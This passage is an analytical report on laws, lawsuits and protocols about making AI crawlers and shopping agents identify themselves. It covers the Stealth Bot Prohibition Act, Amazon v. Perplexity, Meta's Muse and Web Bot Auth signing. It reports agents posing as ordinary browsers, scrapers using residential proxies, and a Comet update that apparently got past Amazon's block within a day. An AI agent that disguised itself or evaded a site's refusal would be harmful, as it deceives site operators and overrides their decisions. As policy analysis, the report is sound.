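Two Republicans and a Democrat introduced H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 media brands, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a bot almost exactly as New York defines a crawler, but it protects all websites, platforms and online services. A stealth bot interacts with them "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". The operator would have to disclose any "proposed" use of a page, such as search indexing or AI training, which is easier than listing every possible use.

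The bill prohibits two things:

- deploying a stealth bot, or causing someone else to deploy one, in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation, and
- intentionally disguising a bot as a person when the bot is used with generative AI.

The lawyer Brown (2026) notes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that the ban on disguise doesn't depend on harm. An AI agent could therefore violate it by loading a single page while deliberately posing as a person.

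The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue for injunctions and compensation. The bill would not give publishers subpoena power. It was still in committee when Brown wrote in late September, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What publishers want from disclosure

Publishers complain first about the cost of serving bots. The News/Media Alliance describes sites overwhelmed by millions of bot hits a day, which slow pages for human readers. Managing bots accounts for 25% of Politico's hosting costs, an executive of its parent company told AdExchanger. New York news organisations that backed the state bill say more than half the traffic on some sites is non-human, according to the newspaper company CNHI.

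They also say that scrapers copy their articles and sell them. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* cites media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein's estimate that scraping for resale is a $1 billion industry. Goldstein argues that licensing talks stall because publishers can't prove who took what, or how much. He expects scraping to become a cost that AI companies budget for once crawlers have to identify themselves.

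The publishers believe technical defences don't solve this because scrapers can use residential proxies. These relay requests through devices in people's homes, so the requests seem to come from ordinary households. The Alliance says some operators hijack the devices.

Publishers say they would use the names to block bots. Danielle Coffey, president of the News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that once bad bots identify themselves, "we can stop them", or sue them. The Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* promises publishers "the tools to block bad bots". One large publisher, People Inc., already blocks every bot it can recognise, a policy that raised the number of user agents it blocks from about 2,100 to more than 30,000.

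Publishers might eventually admit some declared bots, because many want to sell licences and a company that has to give its name is easier to sell to. But the federal bill's supporters, who include The New York Times, News Corp and Reddit (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026), would decide which declared bots to admit and at what price.

### Why some bots visit unannounced

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined a group of 18 civil society organisations in asking Hochul to veto the New York bill (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*). In their letter, the groups defend anonymous crawling by citing two investigations of Amazon, both described by EFF. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon placed its own brands above better-rated competitors. Its crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox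 browsers, so its reporters saw the results a customer would see. ProPublica used a tool that simulated a customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products. If either tool had identified itself as automated, Amazon could have blocked it or shown it something else.

These are good arguments for unannounced visits but weak objections to New York's bill, which would not have applied to either investigation because Amazon is not a news source. The federal bill does cover Amazon. Its ban on harmful stealth bots would probably not have applied to The Markup, since loading search results at a moderate pace hardly burdens a site of that size. Amazon might say that the resulting article hurt its commercial operation, but the bill concerns harm caused by the manner of access. The bill's ban on posing as a human applies only in connection with generative AI, but a reporter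 who repeated the investigation today with an AI agent could violate it, however few pages the agent loaded.

New York's bill more directly threatens people who study or preserve news sites. EFF's Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers, relies on anonymous crawls to find them. Many news sites earn money from advertising that uses such trackers, so a publisher could argue that these crawls cause it economic harm.

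The Internet Archive (2026), a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages, fears that sites would use the required disclosures to block or retaliate against archivists, journalists and researchers. An archive can usually work under its own name if sites let it in, so a right of access for declared archives would solve most of its problem. That right would not help The Markup, whose investigation depended on Amazon not knowing who was looking.

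EFF also argues that the bills target the wrong thing, because aggressive crawling strains servers whether or not the crawler is anonymous. This is partly right, since a crawler that makes all the required disclosures and then floods a site with requests violates neither bill. But the usual technical remedy, limiting how many requests each IP address can make, works badly against a scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of home internet connections. The publishers are therefore right that blocking alone won't solve the problem.

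### How the bills change the operator's choice

In the inequality, the fines raise F, the penalty for concealment, and New York's subpoena may raise q, the detection probability. Neither bill raises D, the value of visiting openly, because neither gives a compliant crawler a right to enter, a lower price or protection from a block. On sites that refuse all declared bots, each bill would therefore work more as a ban on unlicensed scraping than as a disclosure rule.

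To see how much New York's fine might deter stealth crawling, suppose a company scrapes 200 covered news sites in disguise every day for 100 days, harming them. It earns $1 million after paying for proxies and keeps this money even if it is caught. Assume a 5% chance that the attorney general identifies the company and wins the maximum penalty.

The result depends mostly on what counts as one violation, which Martinez and colleagues say the bill leaves unclear. The table shows three possibilities. Its last two columns give the detection probability at which hiding stops being worthwhile. The first of these assumes that the sites block declared crawlers, and the second assumes that they sell the company a licence that leaves it half its profit.

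| How the court counts | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at q = 5% | q needed if sites block | q needed if sites license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site, every day | $300 million | $15 million | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Each site, one day only | $3 million | $150,000 | 33% | 17% |
| The whole operation, every day | $1.5 million | $75,000 | 67% | 33% |

If every site and every day count separately, the fine is more than enough to deter the company from hiding, though a court would probably hesitate to impose $300 million for a profit of $1 million. Under the other two readings, the company would still hide. In every row, the licence halves the detection probability needed for deterrence, and the company then pays for the articles instead of staying away.

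New York's duty to list every possible use could discourage operators from giving their names. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, calls such a list unworkable. If so, an operator that gives its name but forgets one use would be running a stealth crawler under the bill, and publishers could identify it from their server logs. An operator that poses as Chrome breaks the same rule but is much harder to find. The attorney general would still have to show that the crawler accessed the site in a harmful manner, and would presumably pursue the worst offenders first. An operator could also protect itself by listing every use it can think of, but that would tell the publisher very little. The federal bill's test of "proposed" uses is better, because an operator knows what it plans to do.

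NetChoice also complains that New York's bill doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent acts at a customer's direction. The company that makes the agent may write the user-agent string, while only the customer knows what the page will be used for.

### Operators that a subpoena can and cannot find

A publisher that notices a disguised crawler usually knows little more than its internet addresses. New York's bill would let the publisher ask a court clerk, before any lawsuit, for a subpoena to identify the customer using an address. The clerk would have to issue it within a reasonable time. EFF objects that the publisher would not have to show any evidence of wrongdoing first.

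The bill does not limit what the publisher could do with the name. Martinez and colleagues suggest that the publisher might send a cease-and-desist letter or bring other claims. An operator that is identified could therefore face a lawsuit under some other law, on top of the state's fine. The bill itself contains no private right of action, although one of its supporters, the head of the New York News Publishers Association, said that it creates one in a statement in the News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*.

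The subpoena would work best against people who do little to hide, such as a university researcher who crawls from a campus network and whose address leads to the university. If a commercial scraper uses residential proxies, its addresses lead to households, and an internet provider can only name the household. The publisher would then have to trace the proxy company and subpoena it too, and providers only have to hand over information they have. The bill could raise q considerably for the researchers EFF wants to protect and only slightly for the scrapers that publishers most want to stop. Requiring a publisher to show a judge some evidence of harm before it gets a name would reduce this problem.

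Operators abroad are even harder to deter. The News/Media Alliance says that many bots come from countries such as China or Russia. Even after identifying a company, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from it if it had no assets in the United States, so the expected penalty is close to zero however high the maximum fine is.

Publishers can still raise such an operator's cost of concealment, c, by blocking all bots. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. said at an industry event in May that this adds two seconds of delay for most scrapers, and that every scraper forced to pay for residential proxies loses some of its margin. Blocking works against operators in any country and doesn't require a new law, but it also shuts out bots that identify themselves unless the publisher exempts them.

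The federal bill might reach foreign scrapers through their American customers, because it also covers anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone to deploy one. An AI company that orders scraping from a firm abroad could be fined itself, and Brown expects that such companies will need to know how their suppliers collect data. But if a reseller copied the articles before the AI company asked for them, the company can argue that it didn't cause the scraping. New York's bill is weaker here because it applies only to operators that deploy a crawler, and a company that hires a scraper could say that it didn't deploy one.

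## Amazon v. Perplexity: a shopping agent that would not identify itself

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. When it shops on Amazon, it doesn't identify itself as automated. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025, three months after Cloudflare accused the company of disguising its crawlers.

In August 2026 a US appeals court sided with Perplexity, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. The ruling reduced the penalty Perplexity could expect for hiding its assistant, but Amazon would probably still block the assistant if Perplexity declared it.

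### From a warning to a lawsuit

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway, and its visits looked like ordinary browser sessions. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and says a Comet update got past it within a day. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter before it sued.

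The dispute centers on the user-agent string, according to SCC Online (2026). Perplexity chose not to send one that would show when a user had switched on the assistant. Amazon had said such a string would let it block the assistant.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against breaking into computers, and a similar Californian law. Neither law requires software to identify itself. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

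### How the assistant shops

The case turned on which computer does what. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, explains that Comet consists of a browser, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The first two run on the user's computer. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
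2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the user asked for.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as opening a product page, and send back an instruction.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the customer's browser. When the customer logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits. According to EFF, the password stays on the customer's device.

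A request that the assistant triggers thus comes from the customer's own computer and carries the customer's cookie. Amazon can still look for mechanical typing and clicking, as Wang and colleagues' classifier did. But the request doesn't have to contain anything false. Comet is a browser, and it only omits that the assistant is using it instead of the customer.

### The injunction of March 2026

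On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which barred Perplexity from using the assistant in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon's authorisation was necessary, so the customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had refused.

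The judge considered it a close question whether Amazon would probably win. But she ruled for Amazon on every part of the test for an injunction, including that the company would otherwise suffer harm that could not be undone (MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026)). The appeals court paused the order eight days later, and it never took effect.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

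On 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court found that Perplexity itself doesn't communicate with Amazon's servers, because only the customer's browser does. It also found that Perplexity doesn't use the assistant as a tool to access the servers, because the customer accesses them with the assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

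The assistant couldn't be the one that gained access either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's, since Perplexity's servers told it how to navigate the store. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address or card number. Earlier cases gave each side some support. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court had declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data already on the user's computer. Comet's assistant does more than that extension, but the Ninth Circuit gave more weight to the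 fact that, in both cases, the company's servers don't contact the website directly.

The court also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, customers might have committed a crime by letting an assistant shop for them. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so judges resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. The claim under California's law failed for the same reasons as the federal one.

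Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the court considered weak and abstract. The court also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

The reasoning fits a law about break-ins, but it makes liability depend heavily on how Perplexity arranged its system. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks. If the servers also sent those clicks straight to Amazon, Perplexity might be liable, even though the customer would get much the same service.

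### What remains of the case

The Ninth Circuit expressly limited its ruling to what "access" means under the two laws. Martinez and colleagues point out that it did not decide whether the assistant was authorised or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing a website. Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of contract, interference with its customer contracts, or trespass on its servers.

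On 18 August, Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contacted its store directly, the ruling would lose its main factual basis.

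A company can win on the CFAA and still lose under contract law. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA question in a dispute over its scraping of public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. An important difference is that Perplexity's assistant uses accounts that belong to real customers.

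### Amazon's case for identification

Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a business's decision not to take part. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said have the same obligations towards restaurants and airlines. A restaurant can ask a delivery app to remove it, and Amazon wants the same right with shopping agents.

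Industry practice is less settled than this comparison suggests. EFF cites lawsuits by Ryanair and Southwest against companies that dealt in their fares online. But those lawsuits also show that other companies besides Amazon want some control over intermediaries.

Amazon also has reasons to want to know about agents it doesn't intend to block. Its accounts hold card details and delivery addresses, and if an order goes wrong, it helps to know whether the customer or software placed it. In a brief supporting Amazon, the News/Media Alliance (2026) writes that advertisers increasingly want to know whom they are reaching, so publishers need to distinguish people from bots. Amazon sells advertising too, so it has the same need.

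The Alliance is also concerned that a subscriber's agent could open a paywalled article and send screenshots of it to an AI company. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that company would not have accessed the publisher's site. The Alliance argued that a bot has no valid authorisation if it got its login details by misidentifying itself. Accepting this argument would have penalised concealment itself, but the court decided the case without ruling on authorisation.

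### Perplexity's case against it

Perplexity argues that the assistant acts for a customer who is entitled to use the store, so it has that customer's permissions and needs no separate identity. The customer could look at the same pages, compare the same prices and place the same order. People don't have to tell a shop that they use a password manager or a screen reader, and on this view an assistant is just a more capable aid.

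Perplexity also objected to what Amazon would do with the information, telling the court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). This is plausible, since a sponsored listing is of little use to an assistant looking for the cheapest batteries. Amazon itself complains that agents bypass the personalisation of its shopping pages, although it presents this as a loss for customers, who see products that don't reflect their shopping history.

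The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity for a different reason. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that journalists and researchers need automated tools to investigate large platforms, and that these tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, only faster. Researchers have used scraping to study discrimination and election misinformation, for example. The groups feared that Amazon's reading of computer crime laws would expose this work to criminal penalties, and argued that those laws should cover only the online equivalent of breaking and entering.

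Their brief is about hacking law. The ruling gives them only part of what they need, because the Knight Institute also represents journalists and researchers who fear being sued for violating a platform's terms of service, and the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms for users.

The customer's permission is a good defence against an accusation of hacking. It is a weaker reason for refusing to identify the assistant, because an assistant can buy batteries with the customer's permission without hiding from the store. Perplexity's real reason for not identifying the assistant is that Amazon would refuse it. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about whether a store may turn away customers who shop through someone else's software. If Amazon had to admit the assistant, Perplexity would have little reason to object to identifying it in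 a user-agent string, apart from the risk that Amazon would show the assistant different prices or products.

### Why declaring was not worthwhile

For Perplexity on Amazon, D in the inequality is about zero, and H is whatever the company gains when Comet's users can shop there undetected. Perplexity therefore had to choose between hiding the assistant and leaving Amazon.

Detection works differently here than for a sales chatbot or crawler. It is public knowledge that Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon, and Perplexity has defended this in court. But Amazon may not know which sessions involve the assistant. It needs this information to block the assistant, but not to sue Perplexity.

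Suppose hidden shopping is worth 100 a month to Perplexity, each new barrier stops it for one day, and an update to get past it costs 2. Each barrier then costs Perplexity about 5.3, and Amazon would need 19 of them a month to make hiding worthless. If each update took two weeks, two barriers a month would almost be enough. Blocking can therefore work, but only if each barrier holds for longer than Amazon says its barrier did in August 2025.

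A legal penalty doesn't depend on spotting sessions, so q is close to 100%. If Perplexity keeps what it has earned and spends nothing on hiding, a penalty of H − D is enough to cancel the advantage of hiding over declaring. With D at zero, that is 100, the whole gain from hiding. A larger penalty would make Perplexity leave Amazon but give it no reason to declare, since declaring earns nothing. If Amazon offered terms worth 60 for declaring, a penalty above 40 would make declaring the better choice.

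If the injunction had taken effect, Perplexity would have risked contempt of court by sending the assistant into customers' accounts, and F would probably have been high enough. The Ninth Circuit's ruling reduced F to what Amazon can win on its other claims. Damages for breach of contract might be modest, because Amazon has had trouble showing harm and still makes the sale when an agent buys something. A new injunction based on contract law would matter more than damages.

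These penalties are for access without authorisation, however, rather than for hiding. Under Judge Chesney's reasoning, Perplexity lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, so an assistant that identified itself and then ignored the refusal would have lacked it too. The bill in Congress against stealth bots would penalise the disguise itself. A court would still have to decide whether an assistant that merely says nothing is disguised, and whether Perplexity or the customer deployed it.

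The ruling may also make agents harder to detect. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use, which means running the agent on the customer's computer. Its requests then look most like the customer's. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is easier to recognise by its internet addresses, but it now carries more legal risk under the CFAA.

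### Penalties for the customer

If customers are the ones who access Amazon, they may also be the ones who breach its terms. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that requiring people to check for permission before visiting every site could expose them to significant legal risk, but he also sees why the law might support a store that has clearly refused permission.

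Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use the assistant. Suppose a customer values the assistant at $20 a year and their Amazon account at $500. They should stop using the assistant on Amazon once the annual chance of losing the account exceeds 4%. But closing the account would also lose Amazon a customer, which makes the threat less credible.

If the aim is disclosure, penalizing customers targets the wrong party, because Perplexity decides how Comet identifies itself to a server. Most customers have probably never heard of a user-agent string. They can switch the assistant off, but they can't easily make it declare that it is automated. The penalty would affect Perplexity only if enough customers stopped using Comet.

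### Meta's Muse and access by agreement

Amazon used a milder version of this approach against Muse, Meta's AI assistant. It first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began telling people who sent Muse to its store that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violates the Conditions of Use that customers have agreed to.

According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage, which the agent can use without seeing the contents.

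Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, Muse doesn't identify itself. Amazon can therefore recognise at least some agents in other ways, which weakens its argument that it needs their cooperation. Agents also have less reason to hide, because an agent that Amazon can recognise anyway gains nothing by not identifying itself. How long the block lasts will depend on whether Meta tries to get around it, as Amazon says Perplexity did.

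According to the message, Muse violated Amazon's terms by being unauthorised, so it would still have breached them if it had given its name. Amazon can still turn away an agent that identifies itself, because identification is only one of its conditions.

Some other agent makers do identify their agents, but Perplexity and Meta are not unusual. Among the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, about as many looked like Chrome as identified themselves in a way that sites can check. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which proves whose agent it is, but a store can still refuse it.

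Amazon's comparison with delivery apps suggests that an agent maker and a store can agree on terms. The agent might identify itself, and perhaps pay a commission or show some sponsored products, in exchange for reliable access. Amazon and Meta had no such agreement for Muse when the block began, even though they already do business together. Agreements may be easier to reach with smaller stores. Amazon's customers already come to it directly, so an agent may mostly reduce its advertising and its influence over what they buy, whereas a little-known shop might get orders it would otherwise miss. Such a shop has more reason to welcome a declared agent, which gives the agent's operator more reason to declare it there.

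## Signed requests: making it worthwhile to be identified

ChatGPT Agent, unlike Comet's assistant, signs its requests. A signature lets a website check whose agent is visiting without trusting a user-agent string that anyone can copy. Supporters of signing hope that sites will treat agents better once they can recognise them. Better treatment would raise D, the inequality's term for the value of acting openly, without adding a penalty for hiding.

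Several large companies now sign or check requests, but there is little evidence so far that signed agents get better treatment. A signature also gives sites a more reliable way to refuse a particular agent. Anonymous credentials would avoid this problem.

### How a site checks a signature

The main protocol for signing is called Web Bot Auth. It uses a pair of matching keys, one that makes signatures and one that can only check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

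1. The operator creates the two keys, keeps the signing key private and publishes the checking key on a fixed page, usually on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent lists a few facts, including the domain it is visiting, the location of its key page, and when the signature expires.
3. The agent signs this list and sends the list and signature along with the request.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, fetches the key page and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
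5. The site applies whatever rule it has for that key page. It can admit the agent, limit it, charge it or refuse it.

The signing method comes from RFC 9421, a general standard for signing parts of web requests, published in February 2024. Web Bot Auth adds rules about what to sign and where to find the key.

A signature must cover the domain but need not cover the particular page. Anyone who intercepts a request could therefore reuse its signature elsewhere on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for reused signatures.

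### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from a particular key page signed the request. If the page is on OpenAI's domain, the site can reasonably conclude that the agent is OpenAI's. If the page is on a domain that someone registered yesterday, the signature only lets the site recognise the same agent next time. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its key page and set up another, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this.

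A signature also does not prove that an agent behaves well. Cloudflare now continuously checks whether the bots it has verified obey robots.txt and slow down when a server signals that they are sending too many requests, according to its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026).

A missing signature doesn't prove whether a visitor is a bot. The visitor may be a person, a bot whose operator has never heard of the protocol, or a bot concealing that it is one. Meunier and Major say their protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

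Signatures could still raise the detection probability, q, indirectly. Suppose a strict filter would stop 300 hidden bots, but also 500 bots that the site wants and 200 humans. The site will probably leave it off. If the 500 wanted bots start signing, the site can exempt them and turn the filter on. The filter would then catch more hidden bots, but it would also stop the 200 humans.

### Where the standard stands

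The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also standardised robots.txt, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search and AI crawlers, web archives, and agents that act for users. It excludes detecting hidden bots ("techniques for distinguishing non-participating bots from non-bot clients"), tracking the reputation of particular bots, and defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do.

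At the group's meeting in November 2025, so many participants questioned the purpose of the work that the chairs dropped the detailed proposals and went back to discussing the problem, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). One of the chairs, David Schinazi, conceded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

The group had planned to send finished specifications for approval in April 2026. Instead, it adopted the protocol as a working document on 1 September, when companies had already been using it for more than a year. The document is intended to become a standard but can still change.

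The charter doesn't cover agents' purposes, so a site mainly learns from a signature whose agent is visiting. In a separate draft, contributors to the IETF (2026) propose a "Signature Agent Card", on which an operator would also state what its agent is for and how many requests to expect from it. A site could check that the operator wrote the card, but not that the stated purpose is true.

### What an operator can gain

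The most obvious reward is getting past bot filters. Cloudflare has accepted signatures as proof of a bot's identity since July 2025 (*Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program*, 2025). A month later, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category of "signed agents" for software such as ChatGPT Agent, which acts on the instructions of many users.

Sites can also set a separate rate limit for each key page, and might give trusted agents a higher one. This would help bots that run on rented cloud servers, because a key page stays the same wherever the bot runs. Sites mostly recognise such bots by their internet addresses, and Nottingham notes that a bot loses its reputation whenever its address changes.

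Some sites want to sell access to crawlers. Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a server respond to a crawler with a request for payment, on the day it started accepting signatures. Rijo argues that a site must know which crawler is asking in order to charge it. This is true if the site bills later, but an agent that pays immediately may not need to identify itself. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August and made identity optional.

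Paying is attractive to an operator only if the price is low compared with the risk of hiding. If a paid visit yields the same content as a hidden one, its value is H minus the price, p. Paying is then at least as good as hiding when

p ≤ q(H + F) + c

With H = 100, no fine, a 20% chance of detection and a concealment cost of 15, the site can charge up to 35. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, it can charge only up to 20. Signatures make payment easier to organise, but the most a site can charge depends on how hard it is to read the site without paying.

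Shopping agents have better prospects, because they bring the site a customer. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on two schemes for shopping agents, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, which use the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. A small shop that can tell a paying customer's agent from a price scraper has a good reason to admit the agent, even if it blocks the scraper. Amazon objects to agents for other reasons, such as losing influence over what customers see, and a card network's signature wouldn't address those.

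A card network could increase the reward for signing by covering a shop's losses when a customer disputes a purchase that a signed agent made. Shops would then have a financial reason to prefer signed agents, and agent makers would lose sales by not signing.

### Who signs, and whether it helps

Besides ChatGPT Agent, the signers include Amazon's AgentCore, a service that runs browsers for other companies' agents. Google signs only some of the requests from its own agent and calls this experimental. It advises sites to keep relying on internet addresses and to treat signatures as a supplement. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel and Shopify have added support for the protocol, according to Rijo.

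Browserbase, the cloud-browser company that Perplexity blamed for the disguised requests in Cloudflare's test, has also adopted signing. It compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it, and says it is working to recruit more parties to accept signed identities. An operator that signs today takes on the drawbacks immediately but may have to wait for most of the benefits.

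Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how sites treat the same agent with and without a signature. An operator could test this cheaply by sending one agent to a few thousand sites twice, once signed and once unsigned, with the same tasks, and counting how often it gets through each time.

Until someone does this, the evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. Cloudflare's bot detection missed six of the seven browsing agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment. An agent that filters rarely catch already gets into most sites, so it gains from signing only if almost all of them admit signed agents. Cloudflare's default block on pages with advertisements applies even to agents that have proved their identity.

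### When a signature makes blocking easier

Cloudflare scores visitors from 1 to 99, where 1 means almost certainly automated. Cloudflare says its own browser service signs its requests and always scores 1, so a site that refuses all low scores will refuse the service unless the owner makes an exception. Cloudflare promised its enterprise customers a setting that lets them apply one rule to all signed agents, including a rule that blocks them.

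A known bot is also easier to put on a list. Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes a tool that lets a site owner refuse a category of bots, such as training crawlers. The tool adds the names of the bots Cloudflare tracks in that category to the site's robots.txt file and updates them from time to time, so the owner can turn away a bot without having heard of it. Only bots that obey robots.txt are affected, so the tool mostly disadvantages operators that are honest about their bots and follow the rules.

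How much an operator risks by signing depends on how visible its agent already is:

- A crawler that gives its name in its user-agent string risks very little, since sites can already block that name. It gains some protection from impostors, whose behaviour might otherwise get the real crawler blocked.
- An agent that runs on its developer's servers risks somewhat more, although sites may already recognise its internet addresses.
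- An agent that runs in the user's own browser, as Comet's assistant does, risks the most, because a signature would give it away.

Operators whose agents are hardest to recognise without a signature have the most to lose by signing. Many of the first companies to sign were not hiding their agents anyway, so their example is limited evidence about other operators.

### Gatekeepers, small operators and tracking

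The most common objection is that signing will give a few network companies control over which bots can use the web. According to the minutes of the founding session in July 2025, *webbotauth* (2025), participants worried about this. Agent Community, a group that promotes open access for agents, calls Cloudflare's programme "centralized and curated". Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive bots. The traffic requirement is awkward for a new bot, which may need to be in the programme before it can send much traffic.

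Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that a site and a bot need no prior relationship. Any site can fetch a key page and decide for itself, without asking Cloudflare. This is a good answer to the charge that the protocol itself creates a gatekeeper, but it is less reassuring in practice because many site owners leave such decisions to the company that filters their traffic. In an earlier version of the draft, Meunier and Major acknowledged that a public list of trusted keys would raise the same question of who controls it.

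Signing could also become compulsory in practice. The protocol lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signed one. If most sites did this to anything that looked automated, a signature would no longer get an agent better treatment, and a new operator would need one just to start. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and several browser makers are working on a way to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents.

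For small operators, the technical work is a smaller obstacle than building a reputation. They need to host one small file and add a few lines to each request, which is much cheaper than buying their own internet addresses. At the November meeting, Daniel Gillmor warned that the main effect might be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers", and Nottingham said that bots could become more centralised as reputations build up over time. Meunier replied that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. Their success depends on whether sites admit unfamiliar signed bots on probation, perhaps with a low rate limit, or refuse them until they are well known.

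A third concern is that sites could use signatures to track people. This is unlikely if all of an agent's users share its key, because the site then sees only the agent. But site operators dislike this arrangement for the same reason. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that servers see an intermediary and can no longer see the user behind it. If one of an agent's million users tests stolen card numbers, a site may have to block them all.

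Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent by using a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for the account. This should make sites more willing to let the agent in, but it also lets them recognise returning users who haven't logged in. If an agent sent the same code to every site, the sites could combine their records and track a person across the web. A different code for each site would prevent that and still let each site block abusive accounts.

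Under the June 2026 draft of the proposed standard, a signing key "MUST NOT be tied to a specific human individual". The September version no longer forbids this, but warns that a key tied to an individual could be used for tracking.

### Admitting a bot without knowing which one it is

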